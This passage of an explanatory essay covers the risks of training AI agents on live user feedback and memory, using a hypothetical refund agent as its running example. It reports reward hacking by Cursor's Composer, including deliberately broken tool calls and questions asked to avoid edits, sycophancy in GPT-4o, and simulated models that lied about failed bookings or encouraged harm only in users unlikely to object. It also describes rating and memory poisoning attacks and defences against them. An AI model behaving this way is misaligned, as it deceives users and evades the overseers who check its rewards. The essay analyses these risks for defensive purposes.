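An agent that declines 99% of late refunds will therefore still decline at least 96.8% after one round. The limits for successive rounds add up, so after ten rounds the guarantee falls to about 77%. After 45 rounds, the total exceeds 1, which is the most any probability can change, so the limit no longer guarantees anything. At five hours per round, this takes a little over nine days.

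The sum assumes the worst case, in which every update pushes in the same direction. Updates in random directions would partly cancel out, but updates based on customers' ratings are unlikely to, because customers are happier every time they get a refund. If each round pushed towards paying and used its whole allowance, the agent could go from declining 99% of late refunds to declining 1% in about 60 rounds, or less than two weeks, and every update would pass the check.

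With a fixed reference, the same limit of 0.001 would keep the probability of declining within 0.022 of its original value, however many rounds the loop ran. That leaves the agent little room to learn, but the shop can choose a larger limit. A limit of 0.02, for example, permits a total change of up to 0.1. Elastic weight consolidation also needs a fixed reference. If the operator resets the old values wᵢ* after each update, it no longer limits how far the weights can drift over many updates.

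These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe Composer. Jackson and colleagues mention neither a KL penalty nor a reference model for the five-hour loop. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does describe a KL penalty, but for training in simulated environments, and that passage does not identify the reference model.

Even a fixed reference offers little protection if the operator averages the divergence over all conversations. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the model goes from refusing 99% of such requests to refusing 1%. The divergence on those requests is about 4.5, but averaged over all 10,000 requests it is only 0.00045, less than half the allowance. The operator would have to measure the divergence separately on harmful requests to notice the change.

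## How user feedback gets gamed and poisoned

A penalty for moving away from a reference model limits how far training can move an agent, but the reward determines the direction. A reward based on user feedback never exactly matches what the operator wants. A model can exploit the difference through reward hacking even without an attacker, and an attacker can exploit it by submitting false ratings.

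### Two ways around Cursor's reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that Composer learned from live use. The first involved invalid tool calls, which Composer sometimes writes by mistake. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data, so they could never earn a negative reward. Composer then learned to write a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

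The broken calls probably spread indirectly. Each failed attempt at a hard task made similar attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, outputs that weren't penalized, such as broken calls, became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered it.

The second hack exploited the part of the reward that depended on edits to the user's code. A bad edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to favour editing again, however rare edits became. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making far fewer edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

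Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation. But they expect real users to notice each hack, making it "a bug report", whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Their argument works only if the reward captures what users want, and in both of these cases it did not. A user who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded that example. In the second case, the warning came from a measure that Cursor tracked separately from the reward.

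### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure of this kind, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Early users liked the updated model, but it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

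Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI, which had no release test for sycophancy, chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

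The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

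This case partly supports Cursor's argument, since wide use revealed within three days what the tests had missed. But the A/B test, which also used real people's reactions, had favored the update. It also helped that the update was a single release with a known previous version. A five-hour loop could have produced about ten more versions over that weekend, each trained on reactions to the one before.

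A slight preference for agreement in the ratings can make a model agree with users much more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. Suppose a model does this 20% of the time before training on the ratings, and endorsing the belief earns 0.1 more reward than correcting it. By the same calculation as for late refunds, the best policy endorses the belief 40% of the time with β = 0.1 and 65% of the time with β = 0.05.

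### What users reward

Meta ran a more controlled test on live users. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, but those who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active a week later. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying the weight on this reward while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

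| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

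The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to refusals. Filtering out these examples barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell in both versions.

These users gave the cheating model 28% more hearts, so their feedback did not expose the cheating. The model's warmer tone probably explains much of the increase. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading responses and counting words, and they limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no obvious hacking.

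Testing for more serious harm on live users would be unethical, so the early evidence comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. When a ticket booking failed with an error that the user could not see, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations where users wanted support for harmful plans, it learned to encourage drug use and violence. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

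The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss the behaviour too.

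Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had judged harmless.

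The models in these simulations are small and now old, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful behavior would be rewarded. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, have since looked for the same incentive in real ratings. They used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their values, and many of these users expressed regret.

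This suggests that users punish harm when they notice it, so Cursor's argument is stronger for code that crashes than for flattery or an invented booking, which users may not notice.

The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. A reward model also does not necessarily copy all of the bias. Sharma and colleagues took 32 responses to each of 360 test prompts and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. Selecting more strongly for responses the model scored highly did not substantially change the share that could disempower users.

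### False ratings from an ordinary account

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied how much an attacker could achieve with an ordinary user account. The attacker can write prompts and rate the responses, but can't write the responses, edit the training data or access the training system.

In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated examples used to train a seven-billion-parameter model. After training, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the trained model's solutions contained the planted security flaw. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so an ordinary performance check would not have caught the attack.

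The attack was much weaker on open-ended questions about facts. Without answers to choose from, the model mostly answered as it had before the attack, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were false, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Switching to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons between two responses without a separate reward model, also reduced the effect, to 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

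Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do, such as writing insecure code, than to teach it a new fact. If so, the refund agent is more vulnerable, since it can already pay refunds. But they assembled the ratings themselves and trained small open models, so the results don't show how well the attack would work against a commercial service with its own safeguards.

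### How much false feedback is enough

In the experiments on financial headlines, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 genuine ones, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold. The number needed also depended on the size of the training steps, and 20 examples were enough with the largest steps.

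Theoretical work appears to contradict this. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) calculates how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a target behaviour. The number depends on how much data there already is, how strongly training keeps the model close to a reference model, and how far the target behaviour is from the reference model's. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) says these results imply that the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

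Yang and colleagues also considered an attacker who can only reverse existing comparisons, so that the worse response counts as the better one. They proved that exact success requires at least

number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here g is the gradient of the training error on the genuine data, calculated at the attacker's target model. Its length ‖g‖ measures how strongly training on the genuine data would move the model away from that target. β again controls how closely training holds the model to its reference, and one reversal can cancel at most 2β of ‖g‖. If ‖g‖ is 20 and β is 0.1, an attacker needs at least 100 reversals to reach the target exactly. The proof covers only log-linear models, in which a fixed set of features determines how likely each response is. A language model learns its own features, so the bound is only a rough guide.

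The experiments and the theory are compatible if the attacker has to outweigh only the genuine data that opposes the attack. In the theory, the attacker wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, so most of the genuine data can oppose the attack. An attacker who wants to change the answer to a single question mainly has to outweigh the ratings on that subject. Hillel and colleagues similarly suspect that unrelated ratings do little to cancel false ones.

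Suppose 100 of the shop's million ratings, or 0.01%, are false. If all 100 concern customers who report a broken seal, and only 20 genuine ratings cover that topic, 83% of the ratings on it are false. If the genuine ratings for paying such claims are all −1 and the false ones are all +1, the average on the topic rises from −1 to +0.67, while the average over all million ratings moves by only about 0.0002.

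### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can contribute. If the shop counts one rating per account on each topic, a single attacker supplies one of 21 ratings on broken seals, or about 5%, and would need 100 accounts to restore the original attack. This works only if extra accounts are expensive or easy to detect, so the shop could require a purchase for each rating. The limit also discards useful feedback from honest people who give a lot of it, such as an employee who corrects the agent every day. It doesn't help against reward hacking, where every rating is sincere.

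The shop could also weight ratings by topic, and it is safer to give less weight to topics with few ratings. Equal weights would make the attack worse, because 120 ratings on broken seals would count as much as 100,000 on late deliveries. For example, multiplying each topic's average by n/(n + 1,000), where n is its number of ratings, would lower the poisoned average from 0.67 to 0.07. It would also shrink the genuine average from −1 to −0.02, so the agent would learn almost nothing about rare cases. The shop must also choose suitable topics in advance. If it groups all complaints about kettles together, thousands of ordinary ratings could hide the false ones about seals.

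Another option is to have a second model discard feedback that looks wrong, but this could remove corrections that a model can't work out for itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a strong judge model, of the kind a filter might use, preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are approximate, because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human reviewers on the real conversations.

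Delayed signals can catch harm that users don't notice at first. The shop could wait for its monthly audit and reward only refunds that pass it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a model that, instead of a single reaction, predicts several user behaviours over different periods. If hearts go up but people stop returning, the operator can see the conflict and penalise the behaviour responsible.

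This defence works only if harm appears before the deadline and the attacker can't fake the later signals too. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, are harder to model. Waiting a month would be a particular problem in a five-hour loop, which could produce about 140 new versions in that time, so the evidence would be about a very different model from the current one. Averaging the delayed results over many users reduces noise but can hide harm to a small group.

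Robust preference learning changes the training method instead of the data collection. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume that an attacker has reversed at most K comparisons. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose reversal could affect training most, without trying to identify which ones were actually reversed. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

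The tests of both versions used 160,000 comparisons, 30% of them reversed. When the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons, the KL divergence from a cleanly trained model fell from 0.155 to 0.018 with Trim-K and to 0.064 with the softer version. Against a more targeted attack, trimming reduced the divergence by only about 9% compared with the same regularisation alone. With fewer reversals, the lost data and added regularisation could do more harm than the attack. The operator also has to guess K, and guessing too low voids the guarantee, while guessing too high wastes good data. The guarantee applies to log-linear models and reversed comparisons, so it does not cover the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, who adds new examples.

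Certified bounds put a ceiling on the damage from any attack that meets certain assumptions. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, allow the attacker to watch the training and adapt, as someone could in a live loop by testing each new version before submitting more ratings. They assume that each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε, and then choose the training settings that minimise

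b + κ · c

where b is the expected error without an attack, c is the certified ceiling on the error under attack, and κ is the importance the operator gives to security. A larger κ buys more protection at the price of worse ordinary performance. So far Bose and colleagues have worked out the bounds only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, which is a long way from a language model.

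Even for an average, the ceiling depends on which ratings the operator includes. The long-run expected value of a running average is (1 − ε)m + εa, where ε is the false share of ratings, m is the genuine average and a is the attacker's value. In the shop's figures for broken seals, m is −1 and a is +1. If the operator uses the false share of all ratings, 0.01%, the result is −0.9998 and the attack looks harmless. If the operator uses the false share of ratings on this topic, 83%, the result is +0.67 and the agent learns to pay.

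## Labelling where each stored item came from

Ratings update the weights in bulk, but an agent writes its notes and skills one at a time, so the operator can check each one before it enters the memory. Rejecting text that looks malicious misses harmful notes that look ordinary. Several recent designs therefore also record the channel through which each item arrived, and limit what the agent may do on the basis of that item.

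### What a content screen misses

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a content screen in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. The test added 360 false statements, about 1.2% of the memory, to a benchmark of questions about past conversations. None contained an instruction; one, for example, listed 15 Spotify playlists for a user who had 20. The agent's accuracy on the questions fell from 85% to 30%.

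The Aegis screen checks for malformed input, secrets such as passwords, and known attack patterns, and it can also use a language model to judge the input. With the better of two models, it caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a standard test set and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. It rejected none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen would not help without outside facts to check the statements against. The shop has such facts for its refund rules, but perhaps not for a courier's new phone number.

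PromptArmor, which did best in the tests by Dash and colleagues, missed a wider range of attacks in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. It caught 85% of planted messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts and made polite requests. Another filter, DataFilter, caught none of either kind.

The same paper proposes AM-Sentry, a defence that considers each memory's source as well as its content. In its strictest form, a language model scores each proposed memory on seven points, including how trustworthy its source is and whether it contradicts existing memories. A fixed formula rejects memories with low scores, and a second model checks whether someone has manipulated the first. Another screen checks memories when the agent retrieves them. Together these cut the average attack success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on a small Llama model, compared with an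 activation rate of about 60% without defences. The agents' answers became only slightly less accurate.

However, these attackers did not know about the defence, and a language model assigned the source-trust score, so someone who writes convincingly as a colleague might earn a colleague's score. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, had a model rate the reliability of claims from their wording. False claims phrased as "confirmed" and "verified" scored 0.96 on average, and hedged ones scored 0.25. Singh wrote both the claims and the rating method, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed. It does support Singh's conclusion that trust can't be based on something the attacker writes.

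### Four rules for labels

The alternative is to give each item a provenance label based on its channel. Most of the recent designs follow four rules.

1. **The system assigns the label when it writes the item.** In the shop, a policy file from the manager might get a high label, and customers' messages and web pages a low one. The model does not choose the label.
2. **No writer can raise its own label.** A web page that describes itself as approved by management is still a web page. Singh combines channel and content as trust = min(channel, content), so doubtful wording can lower trust, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's level.
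3. **A derived item takes the lowest label among its sources.** If the agent writes a summary or a skill from nine policy documents and one customer's message, the result has the customer's label.
4. **A low-trust item may inform an action but not authorise it.** The agent can mention the item or use it to decide what to look up. To pay a refund, it needs support from a trusted source or a person's approval.

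The rules adapt a principle that Kenneth Biba set out in 1977 for secure computer systems, which is that information may flow from more trusted places to less trusted ones, but not the other way. A strict version would stop the refund agent from reading customers' messages at all, because the agent can also pay refunds. Labels allow the agent to read the messages, but they restrict what it can do after reading them.

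Repetition needs separate treatment, because an attacker can plant the same claim many times. Singh's memory stores each belief as a set of probabilities and updates them with every new claim, according to the claim's reliability r. If there are two possible values, a claim multiplies the odds in its favour by

r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the factor is 1, so no number of claims changes the belief. Below 0.5, each claim counts as evidence against what it asserts. In Singh's simulation, four trusted reports supported the true value and up to 50 false claims arrived through a channel rated 0.2, but the belief never changed. A memory that used majority vote changed its answer in every trial once there were ten false claims.

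The protection fails when the channel's rating is above about 0.55. At that rating, each claim multiplies the odds by 1.22, so 50 claims multiply them by about 23,000. The formula treats every claim as independent evidence, even if all 50 are copies of one web page. An operator who rates the web at 0.6 because most of it is accurate therefore loses the protection against repetition.

### One false policy, three outcomes

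Suppose a fraudster publishes a web page saying that the shop refunds kettles for 90 days without a receipt. The refund agent looks up the rules with the shop's own search tool, which the system trusts even though it also searches the public web. The tool returns the false claim, and the agent saves it as a note. Later the agent condenses this and other notes into a skill for kettle refunds. A month after that, a customer without a receipt asks for a refund on a kettle bought 80 days ago.

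| Step | No labels | Labels lost on the way | Labels carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result | No label | Shop tool | Public web |
| Saved note | No label | Shop tool | Public web |
| Skill | No label | Agent's own work | Public web |
| Refund request | The agent pays | The check finds a trusted skill and the agent pays | The check stops the payment and asks an employee |

Losing the label can be worse than never having one, because an employee who investigates the refund will find a record that traces the false policy to a trusted tool. When the label survives, the agent can still show the 90-day rule to the employee, who compares it with the real 30-day policy and declines the claim.

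Singh simulated this kind of loss. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when false claims passed through a trusted tool and took on its label, and 0% of the time when they kept the label of their original source. The data were synthetic, and the simulation supplied every label correctly. Singh did not build a system that tracks labels through real tools, so the 0% is what perfect tracking would achieve.

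*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a tracker that signs every memory entry and records which earlier entries it came from. In one test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. A system that only checked signatures treated the summary as trusted and sent the email the attacker wanted, because the genuine signature showed who had written the summary but not where its content came from. Memlineage kept the link to the document and blocked the email. In 20 runs with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the email went out 25% of the time without a defence and never with Memlineage.

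The tracker can still lose a label. One version asks a language model how strongly each source influenced a new entry and ignores influences below a threshold. Ouyang and Hou simulated a model whose score starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further summary. The score falls to 0.22 by the fifth summary, so a threshold of 0.3 would drop the label. Counting everything in the agent's input as a source avoids this, but gives low labels to entries that the outside text barely affected.

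Memlineage also treats an entry as trusted by default if nobody recorded its sources. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on such entries. In the harmless test cases, this setting blocked an email that the user had directly asked the agent to remember to send, because that memory had no earlier source either.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) compared several types of defence on eight models. It tested attacks that used planted items directly, as well as three ways of disguising an item's origin: the agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeats outside text, and several planted items that seem to confirm one another.

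| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing links between entries | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's labels, fixed by origin | 0% | 0% |

Louck built the test and the versions of the rival defences, and the test supplied the true origin of each item. The result in the last row therefore follows almost directly from the rule that an outside item can't authorise an action. The failures are more informative. The tracing defence trusted any entry whose origin was unclear. When Louck reversed this default in a smaller test, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%. Attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, and the new default blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

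Louck treats a tool's output as untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, so the system doesn't need to know what happens inside the tool. This rule isn't enough for the shop's search tool, because the agent's query may be trustworthy while the result comes from a fraudster's page. Louck therefore also requires an approved list of tools whose own data the operator trusts, and the shop should leave a tool that searches the public web off that list.

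### Labels at retrieval and labels at action

A system can use labels to decide which items the agent sees or to decide what the agent may do with them. Aegis does the former. It ranks memories by a weighted sum, of which the important part here is

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust

Similarity measures how well a stored item matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted items and 0.7 for ordinary internal ones, so an untrusted item outranks an ordinary internal one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 · wₜ / wₛ, where wₜ and wₛ are the weights on trust and similarity. Aegis shipped with wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, which makes the margin 0.175. The false statements used the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of about 0.32. Ranking by trust therefore barely raised the share of correct answers, from 30.0% to 31.7%.

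Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. The table shows the share of correct answers in three versions of the memory.

| What was untrusted | No ranking by trust | Stronger ranking by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false statements | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false statements and many harmless items | 31.7% | 70.0% |
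| The true answers, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The improvement in the second row is partly luck, because the harmless items contained no answers and removing them made the correct answers easier to find. In the last row, the ranking removed every true answer from the agent's input for all 120 questions, though the agent usually said it didn't know. Karunanidhi estimates that a system in which 10% of the useful evidence comes from untrusted channels would lose about 10% of its answers.

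An attacker could exploit this by getting the system to give genuine information a low label. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted items retrieved instead of lowering their scores, but has not tested this. A limit would also still allow some false items.

Restricting an agent's actions instead of what it can retrieve keeps its memory more useful. Ouyang and Hou compared Memlineage, which restricts actions, with a system that stopped all attacks by withholding stored memories. That system failed all four harmless tasks, including answering a question from an outside document, while Memlineage completed all four.

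Even a restriction on actions can be too broad. If one customer's message in the input is enough to block every payment, the refund agent will rarely pay anyone. Ouyang and Hou therefore check each detail of an action separately. For a refund, the shop might require the amount to come from the order system and the account number from the original payment, whatever else the agent has read. In 13 test cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, blocking the whole action let none of the legitimate tasks go ahead. Checking each detail let nine go ahead, in some cases by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted record, and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

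### Machine-checked guarantees

Two of the recent designs include machine-checked proofs. Louck's design guarantees that no item from an untrusted source can cause a consequential action, such as a payment, unless two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that exact action. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system with three memory entries and at most two sessions. It also checked that no single step can break the guarantee. Louck uses a handwritten argument to extend the result to any number of entries and sessions.

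*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by hiding untrusted text from the agent's main model. A separate model without tools searches the untrusted memory and returns only references to what it finds. If the main model needs to read the text, or tries to pass a value from it to a sensitive tool, the system displays the exact value at a gate, where a person or another model approves or rejects it. Jiang and colleagues proved that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool, and that hidden text can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. They checked the core of both proofs in the proof assistant Lean, for a single user and any number of steps.

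Both guarantees depend on the system assigning the original labels correctly. Louck's also depends on the confirming sources being independent. When an attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third source stopped them. PerMIT's guarantee depends on the gate displaying values accurately, and PerMIT treats whatever passes the gate as trusted.

The designs also differ in what an approval covers. Louck's approval is valid once, for one tool, value and amount. Under PerMIT, the agent can reuse an approved value with the same tool later. If an employee approves an account number for one refund and a large amount for another, PerMIT's proof doesn't rule out a third refund that sends the large amount to that account.

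A security proof also applies to a program only if the code matches the design that was proved secure. Jiang and colleagues found a mismatch in a benchmark defence called "provable policy", which should block outgoing messages once an agent has read untrusted material. The email search tool updated one record of what the agent had read, but the sending tool checked a different one. In two configurations with the model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks got through. The logs are not enough to establish that planted memories caused these attacks to succeed, but the block that should have stopped them was missing.

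### What labels cost

The most direct drawback is that the agent ignores true information from low-trust sources. When Singh sent correct updates through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. This happens because the formula that protects against false claims counts any claim from that channel, even a true one, as evidence against itself. Until an employee confirms a supplier's email warning about a dangerous batch of kettles, the refund agent may keep following an older note that the kettles are safe.

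Confirmation takes work, though trusted sources can do some of it automatically in Louck's design. Removing that option lowered task success from 96% to 77%. But many of the shop's decisions may not have two independent sources, and Louck did not measure how often real users would have to step in.

A model can operate the gate instead, but it makes mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues tested this with four main models, no attack succeeded, but the gate rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests. With Kimi-K2.5 as the agent and a small model at the gate, the average score on ordinary tasks was 71%, compared with 91% when every gate decision was correct. Even when the gate approved everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so much of PerMIT's protection in this test came from keeping untrusted text away from the main model.

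Limits on actions also don't stop untrusted memories from influencing the agent's answers. Louck's design allows this as long as the agent shows where the memories came from. The refund agent could therefore tell a customer about the false 90-day policy and then refuse to pay, which would protect the shop's money but not its reputation.

Labels don't show whether a trusted source is right. If the manager enters 300 days instead of 30 in the policy file, the mistake gets the highest trust label and the agent may pay a refund without asking anyone. Labels also don't prevent drift from harmless experience. If an employee approves one late refund because the courier lost the first parcel, the agent's note may leave out the reason, and the label will still trace the note to a trusted employee.

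## Testing an update before it takes effect

An acceptance test might catch a bad lesson from a trusted source, which labels can't do. Before an update takes effect, the shop runs the updated agent on a set of cases and checks how it behaves.

### From proposal to release

Suppose the refund agent has written a new skill for late returns. The shop leaves the live agent unchanged and installs the skill in a copy that can't pay out real money. It then gives the same cases to the copy, the live agent and the reference version, a fixed, fully tested agent that the shop compares all later versions with.

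Some of the test cases measure how well the agent does its job, such as whether it finds the right order. Others measure safety, such as whether it pays a refund that the policy forbids or obeys a customer who poses as the manager. The shop also needs to include honest claims that look suspicious, because an agent that refused everyone would pass a test containing only fraud.

The shop sets its decision rule before it sees any results. The rule might require the new version to handle more cases correctly than the current one, and to make forbidden payments no more often than the current agent or the reference version, within a stated margin. Without such a rule, people can easily find reasons to keep an update they like, as when OpenAI let good A/B results outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

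An update that passes goes to a few customers first. Wei and colleagues note that a staged release, with records of which version ran where, helps contain a bad update. However, a staged release mainly reveals common faults. If the shop handles 500 cases a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a fault that occurs once in 100 cases will take about three weeks on average to appear.

### How many cases a safety test needs

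Suppose the current agent makes a forbidden payment in 1% of test cases and the update doubles this to 2%. In 100 cases, the shop would expect one such payment from the old version and two from the new one, and chance could easily reverse the order. If each version gets its own random cases, the usual approximation for the number of cases per version is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

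Here p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates. The value of z_α is 1.645 if the shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This gives 6.18 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 1,800 cases for each version.

That test would still pass one in five updates that double the unsafe rate. A more cautious team can instead accept an update only if the results rule out a one-point rise. An update that doubles the rate then has a 5% chance of passing, and one that leaves it unchanged has an 80% chance. By a similar approximation, this takes about 1,600 cases per version.

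Giving both versions the same cases can further reduce the number of cases needed, because the shop can ignore every case on which they behave alike. Suppose the new version misbehaves wherever the old one did and on another 1% of cases. About 670 cases would then be enough to detect the rise with 80% probability. If five cases go wrong with only one of the versions, and the two are equally safe, the chance that it is the new version all five times is 1 in 32. The reduction is smaller when agents misbehave at random, since the two versions then fail on different cases.

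### Noise in small tests

Many systems test updates on far fewer cases. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recuris, a memory system tested partly on simulated customer service for a shop, including returns and exchanges. Under a fixed rule, Recuris accepts a change to its memory only if the change repairs a failed task without making the agent worse on a set of development tasks, usually 10 to 14.

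After the accepted updates, the agent failed 4 of the 42 development tasks (9.5%) that it had previously solved at every attempt. The updates may not have caused these failures. When Yu and colleagues reran the same tasks with the agent's memory unchanged, it failed 25.9% of them, even though they had set the model to always choose its most probable output.

The gate accepted the updates because they did well on these same tasks, so it partly selected lucky runs. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the updates made the agent more reliable. It does show that one broken task is weak evidence against an update, since a quarter of the tasks can break even when nothing changes.

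The overall scores were noisy too. Two runs of the same memory could differ by 11 or 12 points, and the results of all 18 rejected updates were compatible with no change. In a separate run, Yu and colleagues recorded the gate's decisions but did not enforce them. The gate would have rejected two of the three updates for apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. On 86 tasks not used in the process, all three resulting memories scored at least 14.5 points above the starting memory. An operator should therefore first test the unchanged agent against itself to learn how large a difference chance can produce.

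### Many decisions in a row

Noise does more damage when the agent goes through hundreds of updates. The most common rule is to keep any update that scores higher than the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this greedy rule on small language models that revised their own instructions, mainly for mathematics problems, using the same 40 problems in every round. When no real improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and tests on new problems showed that 72% to 100% of these did not help. One agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

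ZayxShawn's alternative, PACE, works like a series of bets. Both versions attempt the same problems, and the test starts with one unit of imaginary money. The money grows by 50% when only the new version is right and shrinks by 50% when only the old one is right. The update takes effect if the money reaches 20, which requires at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit holds however often the operator checks the total, so the test can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

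When ZayxShawn hid one large improvement among the proposals, PACE adopted only that proposal and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule. When the hidden improvement was smaller, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained 18, but 17% of the greedy rule's changes were harmful.

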